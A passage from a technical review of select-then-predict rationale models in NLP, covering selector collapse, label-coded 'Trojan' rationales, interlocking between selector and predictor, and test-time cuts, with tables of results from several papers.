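| Reparameterised gradients | Everything or nothing with Gumbel-softmax (Guerreiro and Martins) | HardKuma: collapse without tuning (Jain and colleagues), only with some seeds after careful tuning (Guerreiro and Martins) |

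Neither changing only the gradients nor changing only the penalty prevented the collapse. Guerreiro and Martins suspect that HardKuma is easier to train because it has both a length target and less noisy gradients. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't settle it, because the experiments also differ in networks, datasets and amount of tuning. Jain and colleagues used HardKuma with the settings from its published code, while Guerreiro and Martins tuned it for each dataset.

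Guerreiro and Martins also measured selection rates over five seeds, comparing HardKuma with sparsemax and fusedmax, two forms of attention that give many words a weight of exactly zero. Every word with a weight above zero counts as kept. Fusedmax also pushes neighbouring words towards equal weights, to favour phrases. The table gives the average rate, with the lowest and highest in brackets. IMDB consists of film reviews and Hotels of hotel reviews.

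| Dataset | HardKuma | Sparsemax | Fusedmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.15 (0.12–0.19) | 0.17 (0.13–0.23) | 0.60 (0.14–1.0) |
| AGNews | 0.19 (0.18–0.19) | 0.13 (0.11–0.15) | 0.32 (0.10–0.66) |
| IMDB | 0.03 (0.02–0.03) | 0.02 (0.02–0.03) | 0.02 (0.01–0.02) |
| BeerAdvocate | 0.08 (0.00–0.17) | 0.11 (0.09–0.13) | 0.26 (0.03–0.98) |
| Hotels | 0.09 (0.07–0.12) | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) | 0.04 (0.01–0.08) |

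On BeerAdvocate, fusedmax kept 98% of the text with one seed and 3% with another. The average over five seeds is 26%, so the other three must have averaged about 10%, and only one run collapsed. A researcher who trained the model once could easily have missed the collapse, or seen only the collapse. Fusedmax has exact gradients and draws no random masks, so a full-text collapse doesn't require sampling noise. Sparsemax also has no length control, but it doesn't tie neighbouring words together, and it kept at most 23% of the text with any seed.

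HardKuma's lowest selection rate on BeerAdvocate is a collapse to selecting no text, which is hard to detect from the prediction error. The largest mean squared error among the five seeds was 0.020, compared with an average of 0.019 for a model that read the full text. A predictor that received no text was therefore almost as accurate as one that received all of it, presumably because most ratings are close to the average. Agreement with human rationales varied far more, with token F1 scores from 0.00 to 0.90.

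The way researchers choose the final version of a model can make the problem worse. They commonly use early stopping, which ends training when the score on separate validation data stops improving and keeps the best version so far. Guerreiro and Martins found that with HardKuma this often favoured versions that selected almost all of the text. The selection rate can change a lot during training, and a version that selects more text usually predicts better. They therefore trained HardKuma for the full number of epochs (passes through the training data). Jain and colleagues chose penalty weights by validation F1, which similarly favours models that select all of the text.

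### Diminishing returns from further evidence

A selector can also avoid both extremes and still stop at the wrong length. Liu and colleagues argue that the standard objective gives little incentive to complete a rationale once part of it is in place. Minimising the uncertainty H(Y|Z) is the same as maximising the mutual information I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the amount by which the selected words reduce uncertainty about the label. Suppose that a complete rationale has two parts, R₁ and R₂, whose information overlaps:

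I(Y; R₁, R₂) ≤ I(Y; R₁) + I(Y; R₂)

Subtracting I(Y; R₁) from both sides gives I(Y; R₂ | R₁) ≤ I(Y; R₂), so the second part adds no more information about Y when the predictor already has the first than it would alone.

The predictor's output function has a similar effect. A sigmoid turns a score into a probability, and it flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose each of two parts of a rationale for a positive review raises the score by 2. The probability of *positive* goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with one part and to 0.98 with both. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 and then to 0.02, so the second part reduces the loss only about a fifth as much as the first.

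Liu and colleagues tested this on reviews of beer aroma. They took the words that annotators had marked as evidence, replaced some with random words from the rest of the review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. As the share of marked words rose, the predictor's accuracy increased and its loss fell, but both changed more slowly above about 60%. The experiment changed which words were selected but not how many, so the 60% does not mean that a predictor needs 60% of a text.

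Diminishing returns alone do not push a selector to an extreme. If the first few words bring most of the benefit, the loss curve drops steeply and then levels off, which puts short selections well below the straight line. The opposite happens with the dataset of "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good". Selecting one word leaves the loss at 0.69, while selecting both reduces it to 0. The loss at a selection rate of 50% is therefore far above the line, which is at about 0.35 there, and no λ makes that rate the best choice. Liu and colleagues' inequality does not hold there either, because neither word helps predict the label unless the other is also selected.

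Diminishing returns weaken the effect of the prediction loss where the curve is flat, so the length penalty, the switch penalty and sampling noise have more influence on how much the selector keeps. With a penalty on every word, the selector may leave out the second half of the evidence. If the penalty is very weak, removing irrelevant words barely lowers the total loss.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the selector on the norm (length) of the vector that the predictor's network computes from the selected words. In their tests, this norm rose faster as the share of genuine evidence increased. On beer appearance, the token F1 score was 66.5% with the standard objective, 72.7% with the norm, and 75.2% with both. Recall rose from 59.7% to 65.3% with the norm alone, as one would expect if the standard objective had left evidence out. But precision rose by a similar amount, so the gain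 didn't come only from more complete rationales. The standard and norm-only models each selected about 15% of the text, so this is not evidence that the norm keeps the selector from selecting all or none of the text.

### When BERT makes the tokens too similar

A selector computes each token's keep probability by applying the same function to a vector that represents the token in its context. If the vectors are nearly identical, the probabilities are too, and any change to the function moves them together. Suppose they are all close to 0.5. During training, random draws would keep about half of the tokens. At test time, the model keeps every token whose probability is above 0.5, so it would select the whole text if all the probabilities were 0.51 and nothing if they were all 0.49.

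Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained networks do produce very similar vectors for the tokens in a sentence. For each sentence in a set of hotel reviews, they summed the variance of the token vectors over all dimensions, at every layer of BERT and two related networks, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. The variance was much smaller in the final layer than in the others. They attribute this to every layer mixing in information from the other tokens, until little distinguishes one token from another.

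Yuan and colleagues use this finding to explain poor choices of words, not collapses in length. They use **degeneration** for a model that predicts well from a poor rationale, one that has little to do with the evidence annotators marked. They use **failure** for cases where the label is right although the rationale is meaningless. Jain and colleagues use "degenerate" for a selector that keeps everything or nothing. A model that always keeps exactly 10% of the text can therefore degenerate in Yuan and colleagues' sense but not in Jain and colleagues' sense.

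Yuan and colleagues count a review as a failure when the predicted label is correct, the selection contains no more than a certain share of the human-marked tokens, and at least a certain share of the selected tokens are punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. A full-text selection never counts as a failure, because it contains all the marked tokens. They applied the test to the standard select-then-predict design with BERT, trained on beer aroma with a target selection rate of 20%. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that count as failures.

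| Share of human-marked tokens found | At least 30% function words or punctuation | At least 40% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20% | 47.7% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| At most 30% | 69.8% | 44.9% | 17.5% |

The result depends heavily on the thresholds. A threshold of 30% is easy to reach in ordinary English. In the sample beer review, "a", "but" and "the" make up three words of ten. The 12.4% in the strictest setting is therefore better evidence of meaningless selections than the 69.8% in the loosest. Yuan and colleagues report that failures were much rarer with a GRU, a small recurrent network, although its accuracy was only slightly lower than BERT's (78% versus 82%).

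Agreement with human rationales shows the same pattern. On beer aroma, the standard design had a token F1 score of 41.8% with a one-layer GRU and 44.9% with three layers, but only 32.0% with BERT. The BERT model kept 10% of the text, so its low score does not come from selecting all or none of the input.

Yuan and colleagues' method, PLMR, selects words without using BERT's final layer. The first seven of the twelve layers select words by removing tokens in stages, and the other five make the prediction. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text. At the same selection rate of 10%, PLMR doubled the standard model's F1 score for aroma from 32.0% to 64.0%, but raised accuracy only from 84.0% to 85.5%. The standard model had been predicting nearly as well from much worse rationales, which they call degeneration.

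The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't test it separately, because PLMR changes several things at once. Without the loss terms that use the full text, the F1 score was still 59.5%, so most of the gain came from the new selector. When they varied the number of selector layers from 1 to 11, seven worked best. They attribute the decline beyond seven to increasingly similar tokens, but each layer added to the selector is also taken away from the predictor.

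## Short selections that carry the label without explaining it

A selector can keep a tenth of every text, as the BERT model in Yuan and colleagues' tests did, and still produce a rationale that explains nothing. This can happen in two ways. In **label-coded selection**, the selector works out the label itself and passes it to the predictor through its choice of words, whatever those words mean. In **interlocking**, the selector and predictor adapt to each other on the basis of a poor selection.

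Researchers call both of these "degeneration", the word that Jain and colleagues use for selecting everything or nothing. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and in Plyler and Chi's *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), it means label coding. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *FR* (2022), use it for a predictor that overfits to the uninformative words a half-trained selector picks, which is closer to interlocking. Yuan and colleagues use it for good predictions from a poor rationale, which can result from either problem. So a method reported to cure degeneration may not help with a selector that keeps the whole text.

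### How one word can give away the label

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example of label coding. The selector keeps only the first word of a text if the label is 0, and only the last word if the label is 1. The predictor only has to check which end of the text the word came from. That one word is sufficient to predict the label, but its meaning plays no part in the prediction.

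If 1 stands for *positive*, the selector would keep "wonderful" from the sample beer review. That looks like an excellent rationale, and a person who saw only this review would have no reason to suspect a problem. But from a positive review that ends "and I poured it into a glass", the selector would keep "glass".

A selector can also reveal the label through the amount of text it keeps. Suppose it keeps every word of the texts it classifies as positive and no words of those it classifies as negative. The predictor then outputs *positive* whenever it receives any text. If the two classes are equally common, the mean selection rate is 50%, which doesn't look like a collapse to either full or empty selections, and the predictor is as accurate as the selector.

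A length penalty doesn't prevent either code. This table uses the invented losses from the earlier illustration, for texts of 100 words. If the selector guesses the label correctly 93% of the time, a predictor that gives the guessed label a probability of 0.93 has an average loss of −0.93 ln 0.93 − 0.07 ln 0.07, or about 0.25, the same as the loss from the full text.

| Selection | Mean share kept | Prediction loss | Cost if λ = 0.03 | Cost if λ = 0.5 |
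|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 20% of every text | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.306 | 0.40 |
| Full text | 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Everything if positive, nothing if negative | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.50 |
| First word if negative, last word if positive | 0.01 | 0.25 | **0.250** | **0.255** |

The one-word code has the lowest loss at both weights, and its advantage over the useful selection grows when λ rises from 0.03 to 0.5. The all-or-none code also does far better than the selector in the previous section that kept one document in five whole. That selector chose documents without regard to their labels, so a blank input gave the predictor no information about the label.

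Training doesn't always produce such a code, presumably because both networks have to learn the same one by trial and error. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that codes are less likely when the model predicts a rating, which gives the selector more detailed feedback than a class does. In its rerun of Lei and colleagues' model on beer appearance, precision at a selection rate of 10% was 90.1% for ratings and 86.1% for two classes.

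The same paper looks for a code in a model trained on review sentences only about appearance, with penalties for keeping more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to pick colours. From a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept "dark-brown/black color". The researchers suspect that it had learned to use some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text, which is consistent with a code that works less well on new reviews. But a beer's colour may also affect what people think of its appearance, so the example is only suggestive. Punctuation is less plausible as evidence. The paper warns of selectors that keep a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the standard model kept only a dash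 from a review complaining of stale cereal grains, and correctly predicted a negative rating for aroma.

### What a fixed length removes and what it leaves

If the selector must keep exactly 20% of every text, it cannot signal the class by keeping all or none of the text, because the share is the same for both classes. The limit has to apply to each document separately. If only the average had to be 20%, the selector could still keep 40% of each positive text and nothing of the negative ones.

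The main limit of the fixed-length remedy is that it controls how many words the selector keeps but not which ones, so their positions can still give away the label. For example, the selector can keep the first 20 words of a negative text and the last 20 of a positive one. Two classes need only two different masks, and a 100-word text has 81 unbroken spans of 20 words, or about 5 × 10^20 masks if the words don't have to be adjacent.

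Plyler and Chi found this problem in models that select exactly one sentence per review. The selector usually ended up keeping the first sentence for one class and some other sentence for the other. Their predictor pools the sentence vectors ignoring their order, so it presumably recognised opening sentences by their content. Hiding word positions from the predictor would therefore not reliably fix the problem.

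They now use a simple check before accepting a checkpoint (a saved version of the model):

1. For each validation document, divide the position of the selected sentence by the number of sentences.
2. Sort the results into ten equal bins, from the start of the document to the end.
3. For each class, compute the share of selections in each bin.
4. Reject the checkpoint if the two classes differ by more than 20% in any bin.

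They also compare the first and second sentences in this way, because the codes tended to involve the first sentence. If 60% of the selections for positive reviews were in the first bin but only 15% of those for negative reviews were, the checkpoint would fail. The check takes almost no effort, but it can't detect a code based on commas or colours. It could also reject a good selector if, for example, reviewers tend to put complaints at the start and praise at the end.

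Holvoet's (2025) master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, tested for any kind of code that carries the label without explaining it. It used FEVER, a claim-checking dataset. Checking a claim requires knowing what it says, and a BERT model trained on the documents alone got only 56% of the test cases right. Holvoet trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. At test time, the models kept a fixed 10% or 20% of the input. The best ones selected none of the claim, yet had test accuracies of 80% and 78%.

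The predictor in these models never received the claim, so it must have obtained the label from the selector's choice of document words. Holvoet also gave the same selected words to a BERT classifier trained on full texts, which could not have learned the selector's code. Its accuracy on the validation data was 49%, compared with 82% for the model's own predictor. This gap alone would be weaker evidence, because a classifier trained on full texts may perform poorly on fragments, but together with the poor result from the documents alone, it leaves little doubt that the choice of words encoded the label.

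The penalty forced these models to leave the claim out of their selections, so the experiment shows only that coding is possible under a fixed length, not that it is common. But some models trained without the penalty also selected only 2–4% of the claim and still reached 75–77% test accuracy. Across random seeds, the unpenalised models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim.

### Trojan explanations

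Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call a rationale a "Trojan explanation" if it conveys information in a way its reader would not expect. They describe three forms. The mask alone may reveal the label, as in the first-word/last-word code. The selected words may stand for labels arbitrarily, as with commas and full stops. Or the selector may indicate one class by omitting the evidence for all the others, so that the predictor predicts that class by default.

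To look for the first form, they trained a small network to guess a model's prediction from the mask alone, without any words. The table gives the small network's accuracy in percent. The last column is for Jain and colleagues' own method, which uses separate training. Dashes mark missing results.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' model | HardKuma | Jain and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
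| SST (two classes) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

The mask contained some information about the prediction in nearly every case, and usually more when the selector and predictor had trained together. In a second test, on IMDB, counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the words selected by Lei and colleagues' model predicted its output with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the same counts in the full text.

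Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove the predictor uses such signals. A mask can also reveal the label for good reasons. In the Wikipedia comments, annotators marked far more text when there was a personal attack, so even their masks would reveal most labels. That case also resembles the default-class form, but it wouldn't mislead a reader who knows that an empty rationale means "no attack".

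Researchers usually call a rationale faithful if the predictor received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that this definition is too weak, because a selection that merely encodes the label meets it. People take highlighted words to be either a summary that led to the decision or evidence for a decision already made, and joint training guarantees neither. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) extend the question to AI explanations in general, asking whether people understand from an explanation what it was meant to communicate.

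A selection can mislead even when the predictor uses the meaning of the words. In an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but sends the predictor the word "disappointed". The predictor then labels the review negative based on the ordinary meaning of "disappointed", so the rationale doesn't show that "Iran" caused the error.

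They propose reversing the order. A predictor first labels the full text, a selector then looks for words that support this label, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. The selector can't influence the decision, because the predictor has already made it. But this no longer guarantees that the unselected words had no effect on the label. The method also still needs a limit on length, because selecting the full text would always pass the check.

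### A third network that reads the words left out

The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* keeps the original order and adds a complement predictor, a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector dropped. If the selector keeps an arbitrary word as a code, the real evidence is still among the dropped words, and the third network can find it. The selector therefore minimises

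L_kept + λ_g × max(0, L_kept − L_rest + h) + penalties for length and switches

L_kept is the predictor's loss from the rationale, L_rest is the third network's loss from the other words, and h is the margin by which L_rest should exceed L_kept. Suppose h is 0.3. With the first-word/last-word code, both losses are about 0.25, so the added term is 0.3 × λ_g. If the rationale contains all the evidence, L_kept might be 0.30 and L_rest 0.69, so the term is zero.

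Selecting the full text also makes the term zero, because no text is left as input to the third network. The remedy therefore needs a length limit to prevent a full-text collapse. Something like this remedy is still necessary because a length limit alone does not prevent coding.

The researchers tested it on two kinds of selector. The standard one receives only the text, while the "introspective" one also receives a label that a separate classifier has predicted from the full text, which makes it easier to encode the label in the selection. The first two columns of results are for full beer reviews with 10% of the words selected, and the last two are for sentences about appearance with about eight words selected. All results are percentages.

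| Selector | Accuracy, full reviews | Precision, full reviews | Accuracy, appearance sentences | Accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Standard, with third network | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective, with third network | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without the third network, the introspective selector behaves as one would expect if its selections were a code for the label. Its accuracy was almost the same as a full-text classifier's (87.1% on the appearance sentences), but the words it left out were nearly as informative. Adding the third network largely fixed this problem, but changed little for the standard selector. Even with the third network, the words the introspective selector left out were enough for 73.6% accuracy.

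Later results are less encouraging. Plyler and Chi rebuilt the method for models that select one sentence. Precision was higher than with standard training on two of six review datasets and lower on the other four. It rose from 47.5% to 56.4% on beer appearance and fell from 71.0% to 60.3% on hotel location. These figures are averages of three runs, and some vary widely between runs. One likely problem is that aspect ratings are correlated, so the remaining sentences can help predict the label even when the selector has chosen the right sentence.

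### Interlocking

A model can also get stuck on poor evidence without any code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), explain this with a text of two sentences, of which the first is more informative. Suppose that the selector happens to start by keeping the second. The predictor learns to read only that sentence and makes large errors when it receives the first one. The selector therefore continues to keep the second sentence, and the predictor gets even more practice with it. Their example assigns these losses:

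| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1, but neither network can improve on the combination with a loss of 2 by changing alone.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let π be the probability that the selector keeps sentence 1. The predictor that fits sentence 1 has an average loss of 20 − 19π, and the one that fits sentence 2 has an average loss of 2 + 8π. The lower of the two losses is 2 at π = 0, rises to 7.3 at π = 2/3, and falls to 1 at π = 1. Training would therefore have to pass through much higher losses to get from the worse sentence to the better one. Yu and colleagues prove that this curve is always concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. This is because each predictor's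 loss is a straight line in π, and the lowest of several straight lines forms a concave curve. Both ends can therefore be local minima. A predictor that read both sentences well would remove the barrier in this example.

One experiment produced interlocking on purpose by first training a predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then training the whole model to predict the aroma rating. The selector always kept one sentence per review, so the selection length was fixed. Only 0.5% of the test reviews had their aroma evidence in the first sentence.

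| Epochs of pre-training on the first sentence | Accuracy | Token F1 | First sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.6% | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| 15 | 80.4% | 49.3% | 31.2% |
| 20 | 76.8% | 11.0% | 80.5% |

Agreement with human rationales almost disappeared, while accuracy fell by less than six points. The pre-training was artificial, but Yu and colleagues saw milder signs of the same problem in ordinary training. During the first seven epochs of training on aroma or palate, the standard model selected comments about the beer overall in more than 20% of the reviews.

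Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each sentence weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns from this predictor, and another loss term keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After 20 epochs of pre-training, A2R had an F1 score of 46.3% on aroma, but on palate it still selected the first sentence 97% of the time. They also suggest that A2R eases Jacovi and Goldberg's concern about opaque selectors, because attention makes the selection easier to interpret. They don't test this, and a selector that learns from a predictor that reads the whole text could still make the classification decision itself.

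FR, from 2022, uses one encoder for both the selector and the predictor, so the predictor's network also learns from full texts. In the same test with 20 epochs, Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of 70.6% for aroma and 52.9% for palate, though the comparison with A2R is loose because FR selects words rather than one sentence. They also planted a label code by first training the selector to keep the first word of a palate review only if the review was positive. With the strongest version of this code, the standard model later had 87.6% accuracy but an F1 score of only 8.8%, while selecting an unremarkable 14.7% of the text. FR had 84.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 51.0%.

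Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025), restate interlocking by splitting the prediction loss into two parts:

prediction loss = H(Y|Z) + D_KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ P(Ŷ|Z))

The first part of the loss, the remaining uncertainty about the label, depends only on the selection. The second part measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones for that selection. Suppose a good selection has an uncertainty of 0.30, but the predictor was rarely trained on anything like it, so its error adds 0.35. A worse selection that was more common in training might have an uncertainty of 0.50 and an error of 0.05. Training then favours the worse selection because its total loss is 0.55 instead of 0.65.

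In Liu and colleagues' experiment on beer appearance, the selector soon stopped exploring. After about 100 epochs, its selections changed by only about 4% between training steps, or roughly two words per review. Accuracy kept rising on the training data but not on the validation data, and agreement with human rationales stopped improving. A selector that had found the right words would also stop changing, so the small differences alone are weak evidence of a problem. Liu and colleagues therefore gave human rationales from hotel reviews to a trained predictor, and on some datasets it did worse with them than with the model's own selections. This supports their account if, as they assume, the human rationales are more informative.

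When the predictor was trained on random selections, the model failed to learn, because most of the words it received were irrelevant. The method instead replaces about 30% of the selected words with random unselected ones during training, keeping the total number the same, so the predictor practices on selections close to the current one. With about 15% of the text selected, F1 rose from 66.5% to 72.0% for beer appearance and from 51.2% to 59.9% for palate, but only from 46.8% to 48.0% for hotel service. The length of the selections hardly changed, so the gains came from choosing better words.

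## Cutting the selection to a preset fraction at test time

A simple remedy for both collapses is a **test-time cut**, which leaves training as it is and shortens each rationale to a set length before the predictor receives it. Jain and colleagues did this with the two models they retrained, HardKuma and the model by Lei and colleagues, because both tended to select all of a text or none of it. They also wanted rationales of equal length so that they could compare these models with their own method.

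### The procedure

For a document of n words and a preset share f, the cut works as follows:

1. The trained selector reads the document and gives each word a score, s₁ to sₙ. In Lei and colleagues' model, the obvious score is the probability of keeping the word.
2. A program multiplies f by n and rounds the result to a whole number, k.
3. The program keeps k words by one of two rules. **Top-k selection** keeps the k words with the highest scores, wherever they are in the text. **Contiguous selection** keeps the unbroken span of k words with the highest total score, sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁.
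4. The trained predictor receives only these words and outputs a label. The same words are the rationale.

Step 3 replaces the usual rule of keeping every word whose probability is above 0.5, so the cut can lengthen a selection as well as shorten it.

The sample beer review has ten words, so a share of 20% gives k = 2. Suppose that a selector produces these invented scores:

| | pours | a | dull | brown | but | the | taste | is | truly | wonderful |
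|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Without the cut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contiguous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All the scores are above 0.5, so without the cut the selector would keep the whole review. Top-k selection reduces it to "taste" and "wonderful". Contiguous selection compares the nine pairs of neighbouring words and keeps "truly wonderful", whose scores total 1.76, compared with 1.52 for the next best pair, "taste is". The cut works well here because the selector ranked the words sensibly, even though it would have kept too many.

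### How to choose the fraction

Jain and colleagues set the fraction f to the average length of the human rationales as a share of the document, rounded to the nearest ten percent. For datasets without human rationales, they used 20%. DeYoung and colleagues had already proposed a similar rule for turning importance scores into rationales, based on the average length of human rationales in each dataset.

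The table gives the average share of the text that annotators marked in each part of the data and the share that Jain and colleagues chose. The last column applies this to a test document of average length.

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Preset share | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 36 |
| MultiRC | 17% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 58 |
| Movies | 9% | 7% | 31% | 30% | 239 |
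| SST | – | – | – | 20% | 3 |
| AGNews | – | – | – | 20% | 6 |

For Evidence Inference and MultiRC, the training, validation and test sets all give the same preset fraction. For Movies, the training and validation sets would both give 10%, so the 30% must come from the test set. The training reviews have the older, incomplete annotations, whereas DeYoung and colleagues collected complete ones for the test set. A fraction based on the older annotations would keep about 80 words of an average test review instead of 239.

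Taking one number from the test set gives a model little unfair help, but someone who had only the training data would have chosen a rationale a third as long. The 19% from DeYoung and colleagues' 50 fully annotated reviews would lead to yet another share, 20%.

Annotators also differ from one another. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' marks on 96 film reviews with the combined marks of two annotators. Precision was 0.69 and recall 0.99, which implies that the individual and combined rationales differed in length by roughly 40%. The length of a human rationale thus depends partly on how researchers merge the annotations.

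The default of 20% has even less support. Carton, Rathore and Tan's human rationales for SST cover 34.6% of the words. The rounding rule would turn that into 30%, which selects five words of an average sentence instead of the three selected at 20%.

When Guerreiro and Martins adopted the cut, they also used 20% for SST, AGNews and the IMDB film reviews. They took 10% for BeerAdvocate from earlier work and chose 15% for hotel reviews, although human rationales there average about 10%. None of these choices is unreasonable, but researchers set the fraction by convention, and a model's ability to meet it doesn't show that documents need that much text.

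### After a full-text collapse

The cut's effect depends on what the model learned in training. Jain and colleagues had already trained Lei and colleagues' model with a penalty for exceeding a desired length. If a run met that target, the cut would change little. If the selector had instead learned to select all of the input or none of it, the cut would give the predictor input very different from what it was trained on.

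A selector that gives every word a keep probability of about 0.999 gets almost no evidence about which words matter. Its final ranking of the words may preserve something useful from early training, or it may be close to arbitrary. If "a" has a score of 0.9994, "but" 0.9993 and "wonderful" 0.9991, top-k selection with k = 2 keeps "a" and "but". If the ranking of a ten-word input were random, the top two words would include "wonderful" only one time in five.

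In extreme cases, the scores may be equal, because computers commonly store them in 32 bits, which rounds any probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1. The selection then depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks earlier words first, the rationale is the start of the document.

A separate problem is that the predictor learned from whole texts but now receives fragments. Vafa and colleagues found that such networks can handle fragments badly. Even a perfect ranking of the words would not fix this.

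This account of collapsed models is inferred rather than measured, but a test by DeYoung and colleagues comes close to measuring it. They trained ordinary classifiers on full texts, ranked the words of each test document, and gave the classifier only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Such a classifier is in much the same position as the predictor after a full-text collapse. They ranked the words using attention weights, gradients, LIME (which repeatedly changes the input and fits a simple model to the results), or random scores. The table shows how far the probability of the originally predicted label fell, averaged over the five percentages.

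| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |

On Movies, the choice of words mattered much more than having only a fragment as input. The fall was about 0.1 with any of the three methods, but 0.33 with random words. A collapsed selector with an arbitrary ranking would perform like the random words. But on FEVER, attention did no better than random words, and gradients did slightly worse. The averages include selections of only 1% of the text, about eight words of a film review, so a single cut at 20% or 30% would probably cause a smaller fall.

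### After an empty collapse

An empty collapse leaves the predictor with almost no experience of words, and the cut then gives it a fifth of a review.

If the predictor started from random weights and the selector kept nothing throughout training, each word's effect on the output is still random. A pretrained network such as BERT already represents words usefully, but its final layer has not learned which representations go with a positive label. In practice, a selector may keep some words before it collapses, so the predictor may have learned a little. Accuracy should still be near chance, unless the model has another source of information, such as the question and proposed answer in MultiRC. This is also an inference, but it would be easy to test by comparing a collapsed model's accuracy with and without the cut.

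The cut may make the explanation more misleading. A person can tell that something is wrong when the rationale is blank, but the cut replaces the blank with two words from the beer review, perhaps even "truly wonderful", that the predictor never learned to use.

The cut also removes the simplest warning sign of a collapsed selector, a selection rate of 0 or 1, because every model has a rate of about f afterward. Researchers who use it should therefore also report the selection rate from before the cut.

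### A working selector can suffer too

Guerreiro and Martins applied the cut to the three variants of Lei and colleagues' model that had collapsed in their experiments, but not to HardKuma. They report that HardKuma "performed poorly" with both top-k and contiguous selection, and that using its own rule at test time was "critical" to good performance. They give no scores for HardKuma with the cut, so the size of the effect is unknown.

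The poor performance may be due to a mismatch between the preset fraction and the fraction the models select on their own. On IMDB, HardKuma kept an average of 3% of the text, so a cut at 20% would have given its predictor almost seven times as many words, most of which the selector had not selected. On AGNews, HardKuma kept 19%, so the same cut would hardly have changed the length. If this mismatch is the cause, the cut should do much more harm on IMDB than on AGNews. The cut may also hurt performance because it keeps the same share of every document, whereas HardKuma can keep more of one document than of another, even at the same average length.

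### What the cut guarantees

As long as k is at least 1 and smaller than n, no rationale is empty or contains the full text. For very short texts, the program has to set a minimum of one word, because 20% of a two-word review is 0.4 words, which rounds to zero.

The cut also preserves the select-then-predict design's guarantee that dropped words cannot affect the label, but only if the predictor runs again on the shortened text. If a program took the label from the full text and displayed only the top k words, the missing words could have determined the label.

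The cut does not guarantee that the selector learned which words matter. Jain and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They asked three annotators to label each of 200 test documents, 100 from Movies and 100 from MultiRC, from its rationale alone. The table gives the percentage of documents for which the majority chose the correct label. The random rationales had the same preset length k as the cut.

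| Rationale | Movies, one span | Movies, separate words | MultiRC, one span | MultiRC, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 88 | 84 | 57 | 66 |

With the evidence that human annotators had marked, people labelled 99% of the film reviews and 87% of the MultiRC items correctly.

When picking separate words from film reviews, the selector did clearly better than chance, so it had learned something about which words express an opinion. When picking single spans, it did only 4 points better than chance on Movies and 8 points worse on MultiRC. With 100 documents, differences of that size could easily be noise. These rationales came from the best versions of the model, so a collapsed selector could do worse.

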